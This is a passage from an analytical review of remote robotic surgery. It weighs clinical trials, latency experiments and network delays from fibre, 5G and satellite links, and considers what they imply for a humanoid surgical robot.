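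The margin was also generous, since remote surgery could fail nine more times in every hundred operations and still count as non-inferior. Wang and colleagues had no earlier trial to go by, so they discussed the margin with the engineer and looked at the da Vinci's reported success rates, which ranged from 79.2 to 96.5 per cent over different periods of its development. A ten-point margin is much easier to accept when a failure means that a surgeon in the room takes over at a second console than when nobody is there to take over.

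The surgical teams judged their own success and knew which operations were remote. The bias in those judgments is probably modest, because a conversion is hard to overlook and the researchers kept video recordings. Bias could matter more for the workload scores. Surprisingly, the surgeons rated remote operations as much less demanding, and the researchers accept that knowing the method may have influenced the ratings. They also say the lower rate of tumour cells at the edge of the tissue needs further research. In a trial this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

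All the surgeons had completed more than 500 robotic operations. The trial excluded people with severe heart disease and anyone with a body mass index over 30. The results therefore apply to planned operations by expert surgeons on fairly healthy patients, and are weak evidence about emergencies in small hospitals.

Twelve of the patients who had remote surgery were in Beijing, and surgeons in the other four cities operated on them. This was a sensible way to test the link in both directions, but Beijing has no shortage of surgeons.

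At least one author worked for Shenzhen Edge Medical, which makes the MP1000. Company staff also co-wrote the phase I trial paper, and the two papers share a dozen authors. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a trial by an independent group with a different robot would add more than another by the same team.

Some patients withdrew, which Wang and colleagues attributed to a lack of confidence in Chinese robots and in telesurgery. Most of those who withdrew chose surgery with a da Vinci robot instead.

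### An interrupted liver operation

Liver surgery is a harder test because the liver bleeds heavily. In March and April 2025, a surgeon in Wuhan used the MP1000 to remove part of the liver from each of six patients in Guiyang, 1,200 km away. An assistant surgeon with experience of more than 20 robotic liver operations worked at the bedside, and the hospital had a spare console in case the link failed or the bleeding got out of control.

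Liao and colleagues report that the surgeon completed all six operations remotely. One patient later returned to hospital with a bloodstream infection and recovered with antibiotics. During the sixth operation, a network cable came loose and the surgeon could not continue for about three minutes, but the patient was not harmed. An interruption that long could be dangerous during heavy bleeding, when the assistant and the spare console would matter most.

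A loose cable and a crushed one caused two of the clearest failures in these studies. Neither failure was related to how far the signal travelled, and someone at the patient's end has to find and fix faults like these.

### Operations across borders, and what was "first"

Aldousari and colleagues describe five operations on patients in Kuwait City between December 2024 and April 2025, with the surgeon at a console in Shanghai, 6,935 km away. The robot was the Toumai, made by the Shanghai company MicroPort MedBot, and an employee of the company co-wrote the paper. The surgeon removed three prostates and parts of two kidneys. The signal travelled about 28,000 km there and back by an indirect route, with an average delay of 166.6 milliseconds. The patients had no complications and no sign of disease after eight weeks.

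In Kuwait, an experienced robotic surgeon waited in the operating room with a second console and a da Vinci robot in reserve. The team had agreed that this surgeon would take over if the delay stayed above 300 milliseconds for more than five minutes, if the network failed, if they suspected a cyberattack, or if the patient became unstable. None of these conditions occurred, though the delay briefly rose above 300 milliseconds in the first operation.

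The Kuwaiti hospital had already carried out more than 2,000 robotic operations on its own, and the surgeon in Shanghai was the patients' usual urologist, who had gone abroad to operate on them remotely. This is a fair test of the connection, but the patients already had access to such surgery at home.

Aldousari and colleagues claim the first cross-border telesurgery on patients in the Middle East, a claim that seems reasonable. They also claim the first reported removal of part of a kidney by telesurgery, but that can't be true worldwide, since Tai and colleagues had published seven such operations four weeks earlier.

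In June 2025 Vipul Patel, a surgeon at the American hospital group AdventHealth, removed the prostate of a patient in Angola from a console in Florida, nearly 7,000 miles (about 11,000 km) away. Starinsky, writing for AdventHealth, calls this the longest-distance telesurgery ever completed. It may be the longest on a human patient, but Patel's team had already operated on pigs over a longer distance, between Orlando and Shanghai. Starinsky also describes the first US-based transcontinental telesurgery trial approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medical regulator. The New York surgeons also had FDA approval for their transatlantic surgery in 2001, but that was a single operation rather than a trial.

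Patel told Good Morning America that the team had prepared a main plan and three alternatives, and added, "I always have my team where the patient is."

The operations between London and Gibraltar come closer to meeting a patient's need. Paul Buxton, who lives in Gibraltar, had expected to fly to London for prostate surgery. Instead, on 11 February 2026, Prokar Dasgupta operated on him from London using a Toumai robot 2,400 km away. Dasgupta did another such operation on 4 March. The London Clinic (2026) gives the delay as 48 milliseconds and names two urological surgeons at the hospital in Gibraltar. The clinic claims a first for the United Kingdom and for the two hospitals, but not for the world. The evidence so far is a hospital announcement rather than a study with measured outcomes.

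On 25 October 2026, Patel operated on a 66-year-old man with prostate cancer in Minneola, Florida, from another AdventHealth hospital 35 miles (56 km) away in Celebration. Patel used a Toumai robot, according to EconoTimes' *Florida Surgeon Performs Robotic Prostatectomy From 35 Miles Away* (2026). The surgeon Marcio Moschovas stayed with the patient. The hospital said the next day that the patient was doing well.

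ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) calls this the first operation of its kind between two hospitals in the United States. According to WDBO's *An AdventHealth surgeon successfully performed remote telesurgery on a patient* (2026), AdventHealth made the more cautious claim that published evidence had not documented an earlier robotic telesurgery between two places in the country, which leaves open the possibility of an earlier unpublished case.

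The Florida trial is more useful as a test of safety procedures than of distance. The researchers are studying alarms, cybersecurity, and how the team responds when equipment or the connection fails. Patel had already operated on about ten patients in Angola, and the Florida patient could have driven to Celebration. The FDA has allowed the researchers to study the system but has not approved it for general use.

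The delays reported for these operations are not directly comparable. The 2001 and 2003 figures cover the total delay between the surgeon's hand movement and the picture on the screen, while the Chinese trials report the network delay separately.

| Surgeon to patient | Patients | Distance | Reported delay | With the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York to Strasbourg, 2001 | 1 | about 6,200 km | 155 ms in total | Surgical team |
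| Hamilton to North Bay, from 2003 | 21 | 400 km | 135–140 ms in total | Surgeon who shared the operation |
| Between four Chinese cities, phase I | 18 | 450–2,200 km | 17–53 ms, network only | Surgeon with second console |
| Between Beijing and four cities, 2023–24 | 32 | 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 ms, network only | Surgeon with second console |
| Wuhan to Guiyang, 2025 | 6 | 1,200 km | 16–130 ms, network only | Assistant surgeon, spare console |
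| Shanghai to Kuwait City, 2024–25 | 5 | 6,935 km | 160–181 ms, round trip | Surgeon with second console |
| London to Gibraltar, 2026 | 2 | 2,400 km | 48 ms | Two local surgeons |
| Celebration to Minneola, 2026 | 1 | 56 km | – | Surgeon and team |

### What carries over to a humanoid

The engineers in San Diego could use much of this experience. A humanoid could receive commands over the same kinds of cable and backup lines, with the same rules for when a local surgeon should take over. In the Strasbourg operation, a remote surgeon removed a gallbladder while people at the bedside applied the clips, so the humanoid's lack of a clip applier would not by itself rule out telesurgery.

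These success rates don't apply to the humanoid, because they depend on the robot as well as the link. The MP1000 and the Toumai were built for surgery, and surgeons had already used both on patients in the same room, which they have not yet done with the humanoid. The team had to recalibrate or move the humanoid 12 times over the two pig operations, and a remote hospital would need people who could do the same.

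The humanoid would also start with a longer delay. If the team connected it over the line between Beijing and Urumqi, the network would add about 48 milliseconds to the robot's existing 156, for a total of more than 200 before counting the delay from the video equipment.

These studies also don't cover the places where Yip and Liu suggest using humanoids, such as clinics and ships with no surgical robot and perhaps no surgeon. Every patient was in a hospital with a surgical robot and had a surgeon close by, and several of the hospitals had a second console. North Bay came closest to a place in need of help, but even there the local surgeon did a large part of the work.

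A humanoid might make part of a take-over easier because it uses ordinary trocars and hand-held instruments. A surgeon at the bedside could move it aside and continue by hand, as people did for the clipping in the pig operations. The clinic might then not need a second console, but it would still need someone who could finish the operation.

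## How much delay can a surgeon work with?

Published limits for delay range from about 100 milliseconds to more than 300. The experiments behind them mostly show people getting slower as the delay grows, with no point at which surgery suddenly becomes unsafe. The San Diego humanoid already has a delay of 156 milliseconds, so whether it could tolerate any more from a network depends on which limit is used.

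### What delay does to the hand

A surgeon at a console steers by sight, and with a delay the screen shows where the instrument was a moment ago. If the surgeon moves the tip at 3 cm per second and the picture lags the hand by 300 milliseconds, stopping when the tip appears to reach its target leaves it 9 mm too far. The surgeon also sees the correction late and may overshoot the other way.

People avoid this by moving a little, stopping, and waiting for the picture to catch up. William Ferrell and his adviser Thomas Sheridan studied this habit, called move-and-wait, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. They had people grasp a small block by remote control with delays of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. Each correction added roughly one delay plus a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds to the time the task took without delay. A ten-second task with five corrections would take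 about 16 seconds with a one-second delay. Ferrell wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1964).

An operator can stay accurate despite a delay by pausing between movements, but the task then takes longer, so a test that measures only accuracy or only time can miss the harm. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency* tested people guiding a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. The participants began to move and pause, and the researchers had to impose a pace and a time limit to stop them. A surgeon can often wait, but not when a blood vessel is bleeding.

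### Varying delay and force feedback

A surgeon can learn how early to stop if the delay is constant. Jitter, the variation in delay from moment to moment, makes that timing unreliable. When an instrument is moving at 3 cm per second, a 50-millisecond change in delay shifts its stopping point by 1.5 mm, and the surgeon can't predict the direction. Waiting for the picture to catch up also becomes less reliable, because a still picture may mean that the instrument has stopped or that the next image is late.

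Most of the experiments used a steady delay, so the limits they found do not apply to an unsteady link with the same average delay. *A New Technological Approach to Robotic Telesurgery with Starlink* (Ueda, Kanno and Sato, 2025) describes the removal of part of a pig's lung over a satellite connection. The delay averaged about 130 milliseconds, but roughly every five minutes the picture or the controls faltered for a few seconds. The average cannot be used to predict how those interruptions would affect an operation during heavy bleeding.

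Some robots also have force feedback, which pushes on the surgeon's hand when the instrument meets resistance. Delay is harder to handle here than in video, because a surgeon can wait for a late picture but a late push moves the hand directly. By the time the push arrives, the instrument has already pressed too deep. The push drives the hand back, the instrument withdraws late, and the hand, now feeling nothing, moves in again. With strong feedback, each swing can be larger than the last, which engineers call instability, and the instrument can end up hitting the tissue repeatedly.

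Delay doesn't always make force feedback unstable. Stability also depends on the strength of the feedback and the stiffness of the tissue. The robot in the lung operation had force feedback, and Ueda and colleagues report no obvious organ damage.

### Tests on simulators and training boards

The most widely repeated limits come from a study of 16 medical students, *Determination of the latency effects on surgical performance* (Xu, Perez and colleagues, 2014). The students dissected tissue and drove a needle on a robotic surgery simulator, with delays from zero to one second in steps of 100 milliseconds. The delays came in random order, and the students did not know which one they had. Task times, instrument movements and errors all rose gradually as the delay increased. The times and movements closely fitted an exponential curve, which has no natural cut-off.

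Xu and colleagues concluded that delays up to 200 milliseconds are ideal and that 300 is also suitable, based partly on the students' own ratings. All the students judged delays of up to 300 milliseconds safe, between 66 and 75 per cent accepted 400 to 500, and fewer than 20 per cent accepted 800 or more. The random order makes this a good test of how delay affects performance, but medical students are not well qualified to judge what would be safe in a patient.

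Perez, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of delay on telesurgical performance*, tested 37 surgeons on the same simulator. Each did four exercises once without delay and then twice with a single delay of between 100 milliseconds and one second. On the last attempt, the average time rose from 156 seconds in the 100-millisecond group to 311 seconds in the 500-millisecond group. At delays of 300 milliseconds or more, surgeons were slower than on their first attempt, and at 500 or more they also made more errors. Few finished the exercises with delays above 700 milliseconds.

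This comparison probably understates the harm from short delays, because the surgeons always made the attempt without delay first. That attempt took the group 207 seconds on average, and the surgeons with a 100-millisecond delay were faster than that. They had evidently improved with practice, which could offset a modest slowing.

In a patient, the target also moves with breathing and heartbeat. Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, therefore put a training board on a platform that slid from side to side 12 times a minute. Thirty-four students, junior doctors and surgeons did four short exercises with delays of 0 to 300 milliseconds. In the most demanding one, they passed six rings from one instrument to the other:

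| Delay | Time to transfer six rings |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | 40.7 s |
| 70 ms | 47.0 s |
| 100 ms | 51.2 s |
| 150 ms | 58.7 s |

The number of mistakes rose steeply only between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

Nankaku and colleagues put the acceptable limit at 100 milliseconds, largely because completion times differed significantly between 100 and 150 milliseconds but not between 70 and 100. This is a weak reason, since the effect of 30 extra milliseconds is harder to detect than the effect of 50. In the ring exercise, each extra millisecond of delay added about the same amount of time above and below the limit, though in the other three exercises times rose more steeply above it. Even at 100 milliseconds, participants needed about a quarter more time for the ring exercise than with no delay. Participants also knew the delays and all worked through them from shortest to longest, so practice or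 tiredness may have affected the results.

Short delays may do harm that the operator doesn't notice. In *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, Ichihara and Miura (2025) had eight students with no surgical experience stitch a virtual bowel with delays of up to 300 milliseconds, and measured activity in a part of the brain that helps guide the hands by sight. One student's data were too noisy to use. The other seven took longer as the delay increased over the whole range. Their stitches landed further from the targets as the delay grew from 0 to 100 milliseconds, but the distance didn't clearly increase after that. At 200 and 300 milliseconds, many of the students had started to move, then wait.

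Ichihara and Miura suggest that the students did not notice the shorter delays and so did not slow down enough to compensate. If surgeons behave the same way, they cannot rely on their own impression to judge whether a delay is safe. Seven students are too few to establish this, and the simulator apparently delayed only the picture, while the hand controls still pushed back immediately. But the idea is consistent with some tests funded by the American military. According to Healthcare Dive, surgeons in those tests failed to detect delays of 30 to 150 milliseconds, noticed delays above 300 and lost confidence at 600.

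Much longer delays cause visible damage. In the suturing test reported in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization* (2026), operators without software assistance made poorer stitches with 300 milliseconds of delay than with almost none. Tissue tore in two of 15 stitches at 600 milliseconds and in seven of 15 at 900.

### Tests on animals and cadavers

Surgeons in Singapore removed part of the stomach and the nearby lymph nodes from three pigs in Toyoake, Japan, about 5,000 km away, with a delay of 107 milliseconds. Chia, Suda and colleagues (2024) report in *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* that the operations took between 151 and 203 minutes, with little blood loss and no complications during surgery. Surgeons in Japan stood by to take over. The team killed the animals immediately after surgery,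 so nobody could check whether the new joins between stomach and bowel healed.

Before the operations, three surgeons tied stitches in a synthetic model over four networks, with total delays of 107, 107, 124 and 132 milliseconds. Each surgeon did the task three times per network without knowing which network they were using. The median times were 74, 87, 87 and 74 seconds, and the differences were not statistically significant.

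Chia and colleagues' test can't support their conclusion that delays of 107 to 132 milliseconds had no impact on the surgeons, because nobody did the task without a delay for comparison. It shows at most that an extra 25 milliseconds made no difference large enough to detect with three people. Task times on the two networks with identical delays differed by 13 seconds, as much as for any pair, so random variation could easily have hidden a small effect. The researchers also describe the delays as well below acceptable thresholds, although they had aimed for a total below 100 milliseconds and none of the networks achieved it.

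*Influence of network latency and bandwidth on robot-assisted laparoscopic telesurgery* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2025) tested longer delays. Six experienced surgeons in Beijing operated on pigs in Sanya, nearly 3,000 km away, with total delays of 170, 270 and 320 milliseconds. Their tasks included repairing a bladder or bowel and removing part of a kidney. They finished safely at every delay. They reported more time pressure and effort at 320 milliseconds than at 170, with effort rising from 1.3 to 3.3 on a scale that goes up to 20.

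The researchers took the heavier workload as a sign of reduced safety, decided not to test longer delays, and called 320 milliseconds the upper acceptable limit. That figure is only the longest delay they tested. Of the study's 108 operations, 93 ran at the system's normal delay of about 170 milliseconds, so they provide no evidence about longer delays.

In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, Takahashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2023) inserted delays of up to 200 milliseconds while 16 surgeons performed operations on pigs, including gallbladder removal. Operating times showed no significant differences, although total time is an insensitive measure when the delay changes partway through an operation. The eight senior advisers tended to give lower ratings at delays of 150 milliseconds or more, but the eight trainees did not.

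The strongest evidence that surgeons can tolerate long delays comes from *Tele-Robotic Surgery for Combat Casualty Care*, a study by Merchant, Bianco and colleagues of surgery for wounded sailors and soldiers. Four surgeons did 26 dissections of gallbladders and sections of bowel in cadavers 1,096 km away, with total delays of 78 to 378 milliseconds. Ratings of their performance stayed between 4 and 5 out of 5 and did not fall as the delay rose. Gallbladder dissections took no longer with more delay, and bowel dissections got faster.

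A longer delay can't make a surgeon faster, so something else must have influenced the bowel times. Practice is the obvious explanation if the longer delays tended to come later. A cadaver also doesn't breathe or bleed, which removes two of the main reasons to worry about delay. The study is good evidence that experienced surgeons can dissect still tissue with more than 300 milliseconds of delay, but little evidence of how they would handle an emergency.

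### Why the limits differ

As in the operations on patients, researchers don't all count the same parts of the delay. In *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan*, Morohashi, Hakamada and colleagues (2022) measured a network delay of 4 milliseconds on one line between two hospitals, but the picture was 92 milliseconds old by the time it got from the camera to the surgeon's screen.

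The delay figures from Nankaku and colleagues include the network and video processing but not the robot's own mechanical delay, which they say is usually less than 100 milliseconds. Their 100-millisecond limit could therefore mean a total of up to about 200 milliseconds between the surgeon's hand movement and the picture of it. That would be close to the 200 milliseconds that Xu and colleagues call ideal, and would explain part of the apparent disagreement.

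| Suggested limit | Source | What the delay covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | Nankaku and colleagues | Network and video | Times on a moving training board |
| 200 ms ideal, 300 ms suitable | Xu and colleagues | Hand to picture | Students' performance and ratings |
| Below 300 ms | Perez and colleagues | Hand to picture | Surgeons' times on a simulator |
| 320 ms | Wang, Ai and colleagues | Hand to picture | Workload; longest delay tested |

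The limit also depends on which outcome researchers measure. People slow down well before they make many more mistakes, and they may make small errors before they notice any delay. A researcher who looks for the first measurable slowing will find a much lower limit than one who asks whether surgeons can finish the task. In *Effects of latency on telesurgery*, Rayman, Primak and colleagues applied the second standard to a series of laboratory tasks and judged telesurgery feasible even with a delay of about 600 milliseconds.

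The humanoid adds 156 milliseconds of delay before the picture returns. If the total delay from the surgeon's hand movement to the picture were limited to 200 milliseconds, 44 milliseconds would remain for the network and video combined. A 320-millisecond limit would leave 164 milliseconds.

### Limits repeated by citation

The oldest limit is based on surprisingly little evidence. Marescaux and colleagues wrote in 2002 that their research had "estimated" a maximum delay of about 300 milliseconds. Scientific American had reported the figure as 330 and traced it to practice operations on pigs. According to Nankaku and colleagues, the evidence came from operations on six pigs and the patient in Strasbourg, with an average delay of 155 milliseconds, about half the supposed limit. *Telemedicine Applications in the Era of COVID-19* repeats the 330 figure about two decades later.

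Later papers have similarly repeated the students' 200-millisecond figure. Rocco, Moschovas and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from telesurgery expert conference on recent clinical experience*, call it the "recognized" ideal, with delays of up to 300 milliseconds still acceptable. Rajappa, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2025), in *From Concept to Clinical Practice*, cite it as evidence that a remote hernia repair in India was safe. Both papers cite the same simulator study without mentioning that its participants were medical students. Liang and colleagues also took their 150-millisecond limit from earlier studies.

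Papers that cite earlier experiments on delay can misreport them. In *Latency thresholds in telesurgery*, Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) reasonably ask whether claims about delay go beyond the evidence. But they also write that delays beyond 320 milliseconds impaired suturing in animal studies, citing the study between Beijing and Sanya, which tested no delay longer than that. Similarly, Nankaku and colleagues report that Anvari's group in Ontario found a delay of 500 milliseconds acceptable. The five surgeons in that experiment could finish their tasks with such a delay but made more errors. The experiment did not establish how the delay would affect patients.

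### Does training remove the problem?

Merchant and colleagues write that experienced surgeons "rapidly develop cognitive and motor adaptation" to delay. Perez and colleagues also saw some adaptation, as the surgeons they tested tended to do better on their second attempt with delay than on their first.

Practice did not eliminate the effect of delay. On that second attempt, the group with 500 milliseconds still took about twice as long as the group with 100. The five senior surgeons in the moving-board study also slowed down, despite their experience with robots. When the delay rose from 100 to 150 milliseconds, their typical time for moving a set of sticks rose from 28.3 to 36.8 seconds. Nankaku and colleagues conclude that experienced surgeons with a 100-millisecond delay could "outperform" less experienced ones with none, but their results don't show this. The two groups mostly took about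 the same time, and the experienced surgeons were slower in the rope exercise.

With practice, a surgeon can learn to predict the instrument's movements, because it follows the surgeon's own hand. Even a practised surgeon can't see a sudden bleed until the picture arrives. Training should therefore help most with planned dissection in still tissue and least with unexpected events. To measure how much it can help, researchers would have to train surgeons with a fixed delay for weeks and then compare them with equally practised surgeons who had no delay. The experiments so far gave people a few attempts, or at most a few sessions.

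Nobody has yet tested the humanoid with an added network delay, which might impair its performance more than it did that of the robots in these tests. The humanoid's instrument needs frequent correction, and in Ferrell's experiments every correction added another delay. With practice, a surgeon could learn how the robot tends to move, but a more accurate arm would need fewer corrections from every user.

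## How much delay do real connections add?

A good fibre-optic line within one country adds about 4 to 50 milliseconds of delay, and a line between continents can add 160 to 200. The satellite internet service Starlink added about 130 in the pig lung operation in Japan, and a geostationary satellite adds more than 600. Distance sets a minimum delay for each kind of link, but the route and the equipment often add more than the distance does.

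### The minimum set by distance

Light travels through glass optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space, so each kilometre takes about 4.9 microseconds. When the surgeon is 1,000 km from the patient, the command to the robot and the picture sent back travel 2,000 km in total. That takes about 10 milliseconds, and no improvement in the equipment can shorten it.

Real connections have roughly twice the minimum delay of a perfectly straight fibre. The table compares that minimum with the average delays in the randomised trial in China and in the last four operations between Shanghai and Kuwait.

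| Line | Distance | Minimum round trip | Measured round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Hefei | 1,000 km | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Beijing–Harbin | about 1,300 km | 13 ms | 23 ms |
| Beijing–Hangzhou | about 1,300 km | 13 ms | 31 ms |
| Beijing–Urumqi | 2,800 km | 27 ms | 48 ms |
| Shanghai–Kuwait City | 6,935 km | 68 ms | 164 ms |

Wang and colleagues describe the delay on their four lines as proportional to distance, which is only roughly true. Harbin and Hangzhou are about equally far from Beijing, but the delay on the Hangzhou line was 8 milliseconds longer and varied much more.

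Aldousari and colleagues also give the length of the Kuwait route, which helps explain the extra time. The signals went through Dubai and a relay server, covering about 28,000 km per round trip instead of just under 14,000. Light takes 137 milliseconds to travel 28,000 km in fibre, and the measured average was 164. The detour therefore added about 69 milliseconds and everything else on the link about 27, so a more direct route would have reduced the delay more than faster equipment.

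Signals can take a long route even between neighbouring cities. In *Remote robot-assisted pancreatoduodenectomy for one patient with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*, the surgeon in Guangzhou was 600 km from the patient in Nanning, but the network path was 2,841 km long. The median delay was still only 25 milliseconds. Over short distances, distance is a poor predictor of delay. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* cites an operation over 300 km with an average delay of 61 milliseconds, about twenty times the minimum possible over that distance.

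The minimum also helps identify published delays that cover only one direction. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai-developed medical robot performs world's longest remote surgery* (2024) gives a delay of about 100 milliseconds for an operation on a patient in Africa, over a round trip of more than 30,000 km. The minimum for that distance is about 147 milliseconds. The article says its figure is one-way, so the surgeon's delay was about 200 milliseconds.

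Other accounts are less clear. Aldousari and colleagues cite two experiments between Orlando and Shanghai, about 13,000 km apart, with average delays of 139 and 296 milliseconds. A signal would take 127 milliseconds to make the round trip through a straight fibre, so if 139 were the round-trip delay, detours and equipment would have added only 12. It is more likely the one-way delay, since doubling it gives 278, close to the other result.

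### What the equipment adds

Every router, firewall and relay server along the route adds a short delay. *The Feasibility of Telerobotic Pancreaticojejunostomy Using a Surgical Robot* reports an average delay of 12 milliseconds on a commercial line with guaranteed capacity and 2 milliseconds on an all-optical network. An all-optical network is faster because it avoids converting signals between light and electricity along the way.

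The video equipment adds its own delay on top of the network delay. The camera forms a picture, one device compresses it, another decompresses it, and the screen displays it. In *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan*, the camera and screen took 29 milliseconds, and compression and decompression took 61.

Newer equipment is faster. Nakauchi, Suda and colleagues measured 25 milliseconds of processing delay with the hinotori, a purpose-built Japanese surgical robot (*Establishment of a new practical telesurgical platform*, 2022). Takahashi, Hakamada and colleagues found the same processing delay with a hinotori 150 km away (*Reappraisal of telesurgery in the era of high‐speed, high‐bandwidth, secure communications*, 2022). Moving the surgeon from the robot's room to the other hospital added 29 milliseconds in total.

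A sharp picture requires a lot of data. Takahashi and colleagues used 145 megabits per second, far more than many rural connections can send, and the surgeons still rated the remote picture slightly lower than the local one (4.5 out of 5 against 4.9). Stronger compression would allow a slower connection, but it adds delay and loses detail.

A line can also have too little capacity even when its delay is short, so a hospital that tests only the delay could miss the problem. When the team in the 2021 Japanese experiment cut the line's capacity to 5 megabits per second, the delay stayed at 4 milliseconds, but some of the video data was lost and some surgeons found the picture hard to see. The researchers recommended at least 10 megabits per second for their system. *Impact of the suboptimal communication network environment on telerobotic surgery performance* also reported a 4-millisecond delay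 on a line with a capacity of 3 megabits per second, less than the 5.2 megabits per second that the robot's signals alone averaged.

In some systems, the robot and its video equipment cause nearly all the delay. *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* reports an average delay of 429 milliseconds from the surgeon's command to the picture of the result. The delay differed by only 17 milliseconds between the fastest and slowest of three sites, which were 3, 20 and 600 km away. This robot was built for eye surgery, so even a purpose-built surgical robot can have a long delay.

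### 5G and satellites

The radio signal of 5G, the current generation of mobile network, covers only the stretch between the hospital and a nearby mast, and cables usually carry the data the rest of the way. 5G can therefore replace the last few kilometres of fibre but can't shorten a long route, though news reports often credit it with making telesurgery possible. Sun Yat-sen University reports a 5G operation on a patient in Beijing by a surgeon in Hamburg, with an average delay of 125 milliseconds over about 12,000 km, most of which must be the time light takes to travel through the cable.

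An operation described as 5G surgery may not use 5G to control the robot. Liao and colleagues write that they removed parts of six patients' livers "via 5G networks", but they also report that a dedicated optical line carried the robot's signals. The 5G connection carried the conversation between the two teams and a live view of the operation.

An older mobile network can be much slower. *Exploring the potential role of telesurgery in the Middle East* describes a surgeon in Doha who operated on a removed pig kidney in Shanghai through a relay server in Hong Kong. The surgeon's 4G connection to the relay added about 140 milliseconds of delay, and the robot's broadband connection added about 40 more.

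Satellites reach places that have neither cables nor masts. A geostationary satellite orbits 35,786 km above the equator once a day, so it appears to stay at one point in the sky and a fixed dish can stay pointed at it. Each command travels up to the satellite and back down, and the picture returns the same way, for a total of at least 143,000 km. Radio waves take 477 milliseconds to cover that distance, even if the surgeon and patient are in neighboring villages.

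At the start of 2025, Chinese state television reported that surgeons in Lhasa, Dali and Sanya had operated on five patients in Beijing through the geostationary satellite Apstar-6D. The operations were on the liver, gallbladder or pancreas, according to SatNews' *Surgery via satellite* (2025). A publisher's release, KeAi's *Geostationary Satellite Breaks Down Geographical Barriers in Ultra-Remote Robotic Hepatectomy* (2025), reports a delay of 632 milliseconds and data loss of 2.8 per cent for two liver patients, who were probably among the five. Both patients went home within 24 hours with at most minor complications. The team used software to compensate for the delay, so the result doesn't show that surgeons can manage a 632-millisecond delay without it.

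Publicity for these operations makes the satellite sound better than it is. The cable from Beijing to Urumqi has less than a tenth of this satellite's delay, yet Health Policy Watch's *China pioneers remote surgeries using robots and a satellite* states that satellites are faster than ground-based systems. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, but Rong Liu, who led the liver operations, said in the release that satellites extend a robot's "service radius" from 5,000 km to 150,000 km. The larger number is roughly the distance the signal travels, which causes the long delay.

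Starlink's satellites orbit about 550 km up. Even if both ends of the lung operation used a satellite and the signals then crossed the 1,000 km between them by fibre, distance would account for only about 25 of the 130 milliseconds of delay. Ueda and colleagues suspect that torrential rain over Fukuoka that day was the main cause. They also list as possible causes a cloud service that encrypted the connection, the robot's processing and video compression. Processing and compression don't fit their description of the 130 milliseconds as "pure communication delay", or their method, which was to time a short message to the console and back. If the 130 milliseconds excludes them, the surgeon's total delay was longer.

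The researchers did not establish why the connection faltered for a few seconds about every five minutes. The dish may have been switching from one satellite to the next, or rain may have weakened the signal. A hospital could postpone an operation to avoid rain, but it could not avoid the switches between satellites.

### What connections do remote places have?

There seems to be no survey of the connections that village clinics and field hospitals actually have, so only individual examples are available. Delay is low in some remote regions. Sichuan University reports an operation in which the surgeon was in Chengdu and the patient was in a hospital in Tibet, with a round trip of about 40 milliseconds. In northern Japan, the delay between two hospitals 150 km apart was 10 milliseconds on an ordinary commercial line without guaranteed capacity. But these were all established hospitals, and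 a small clinic may be far from the nearest fibre connection.

Starlink is probably the most realistic choice for such a clinic. It needs a small dish and a modem. Ueda and colleagues paid US$180 a month for the business service, though communications for their experiment cost about $6,220 in total. By comparison, the Strasbourg team expected to pay $100,000 or more a year for a dedicated line.

A ship at sea has no cable and soon loses the mobile networks on shore, so it depends on satellites. Merchant and colleagues had ships in mind when they added up to 300 milliseconds to a 28-millisecond cable connection in their cadaver tests. The longest delay they tested was well above the delay measured on Starlink but only about half the delay through Apstar-6D. Their favourable results therefore support surgery on a ship with a low-orbit service, but provide little evidence either way for a ship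 with only a geostationary link.

The delay at a field hospital could be almost anything, depending on where it is and which networks still work. Liu argued that satellites would be critical for rescues in battle and after earthquakes. But the liver operations had a 5G connection as a backup, and a war or an earthquake may well knock out the local masts.

### Adding the humanoid's own delay

The robot in Merchant and colleagues' tests had a delay of its own of 50 milliseconds, against the San Diego humanoid's 156. Adding the round trip over each link to these two figures gives a rough budget:

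| Connection | Network round trip | Humanoid | Humanoid with video | Purpose-built robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated line, Beijing–Urumqi | 47.5 ms | 204 ms | 244–294 ms | 98 ms |
| Starlink, Fukuoka–Fukushima | 130 ms | 286 ms | 326–376 ms | 180 ms |
| Fibre, Shanghai–Kuwait City | 164 ms | 320 ms | 360–410 ms | 214 ms |
| Geostationary satellite, distance alone | 477 ms | 633 ms | 673–723 ms | 527 ms |
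| Geostationary satellite, as measured | 632 ms | 788 ms | 828–878 ms | 682 ms |

The simple sums are too low because they include the time the picture takes to travel back over the network but not the time the equipment takes to capture, compress, decompress and display it. The "with video" column adds 40 milliseconds for equipment like that in Tai and colleagues' trial and 90 for the slower equipment in the 2021 Japanese experiment. The figure for the purpose-built robot would need a similar addition, unless its 50 milliseconds already includes some of the video delay.

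With video included, only the dedicated line would keep the humanoid's delay below 320 milliseconds, the longest delay in the Beijing–Sanya pig operations. The purpose-built robot would stay below that on every link except the geostationary satellite. A fast robot could therefore make a doubtful Starlink connection usable, but a geostationary connection would be far from quick with either robot.

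The humanoid's extra 106 milliseconds of delay is about what a real line adds over 5,000 km at the speeds in the first table. Leaving video compression aside, a surgeon using the purpose-built robot from 5,000 km away would have about the same delay as the San Diego surgeon had using the humanoid from beside the operating table.

### When the connection drops

If the Starlink link faltered once every five minutes, it did so about 33 times during the lung operation, which took 2 hours and 44 minutes. At three seconds each, the interruptions would total less than two minutes, about 1 per cent of the operation. But losing the picture for three seconds while cutting beside an artery is more dangerous than working with a steady extra 50 milliseconds of delay throughout the operation.

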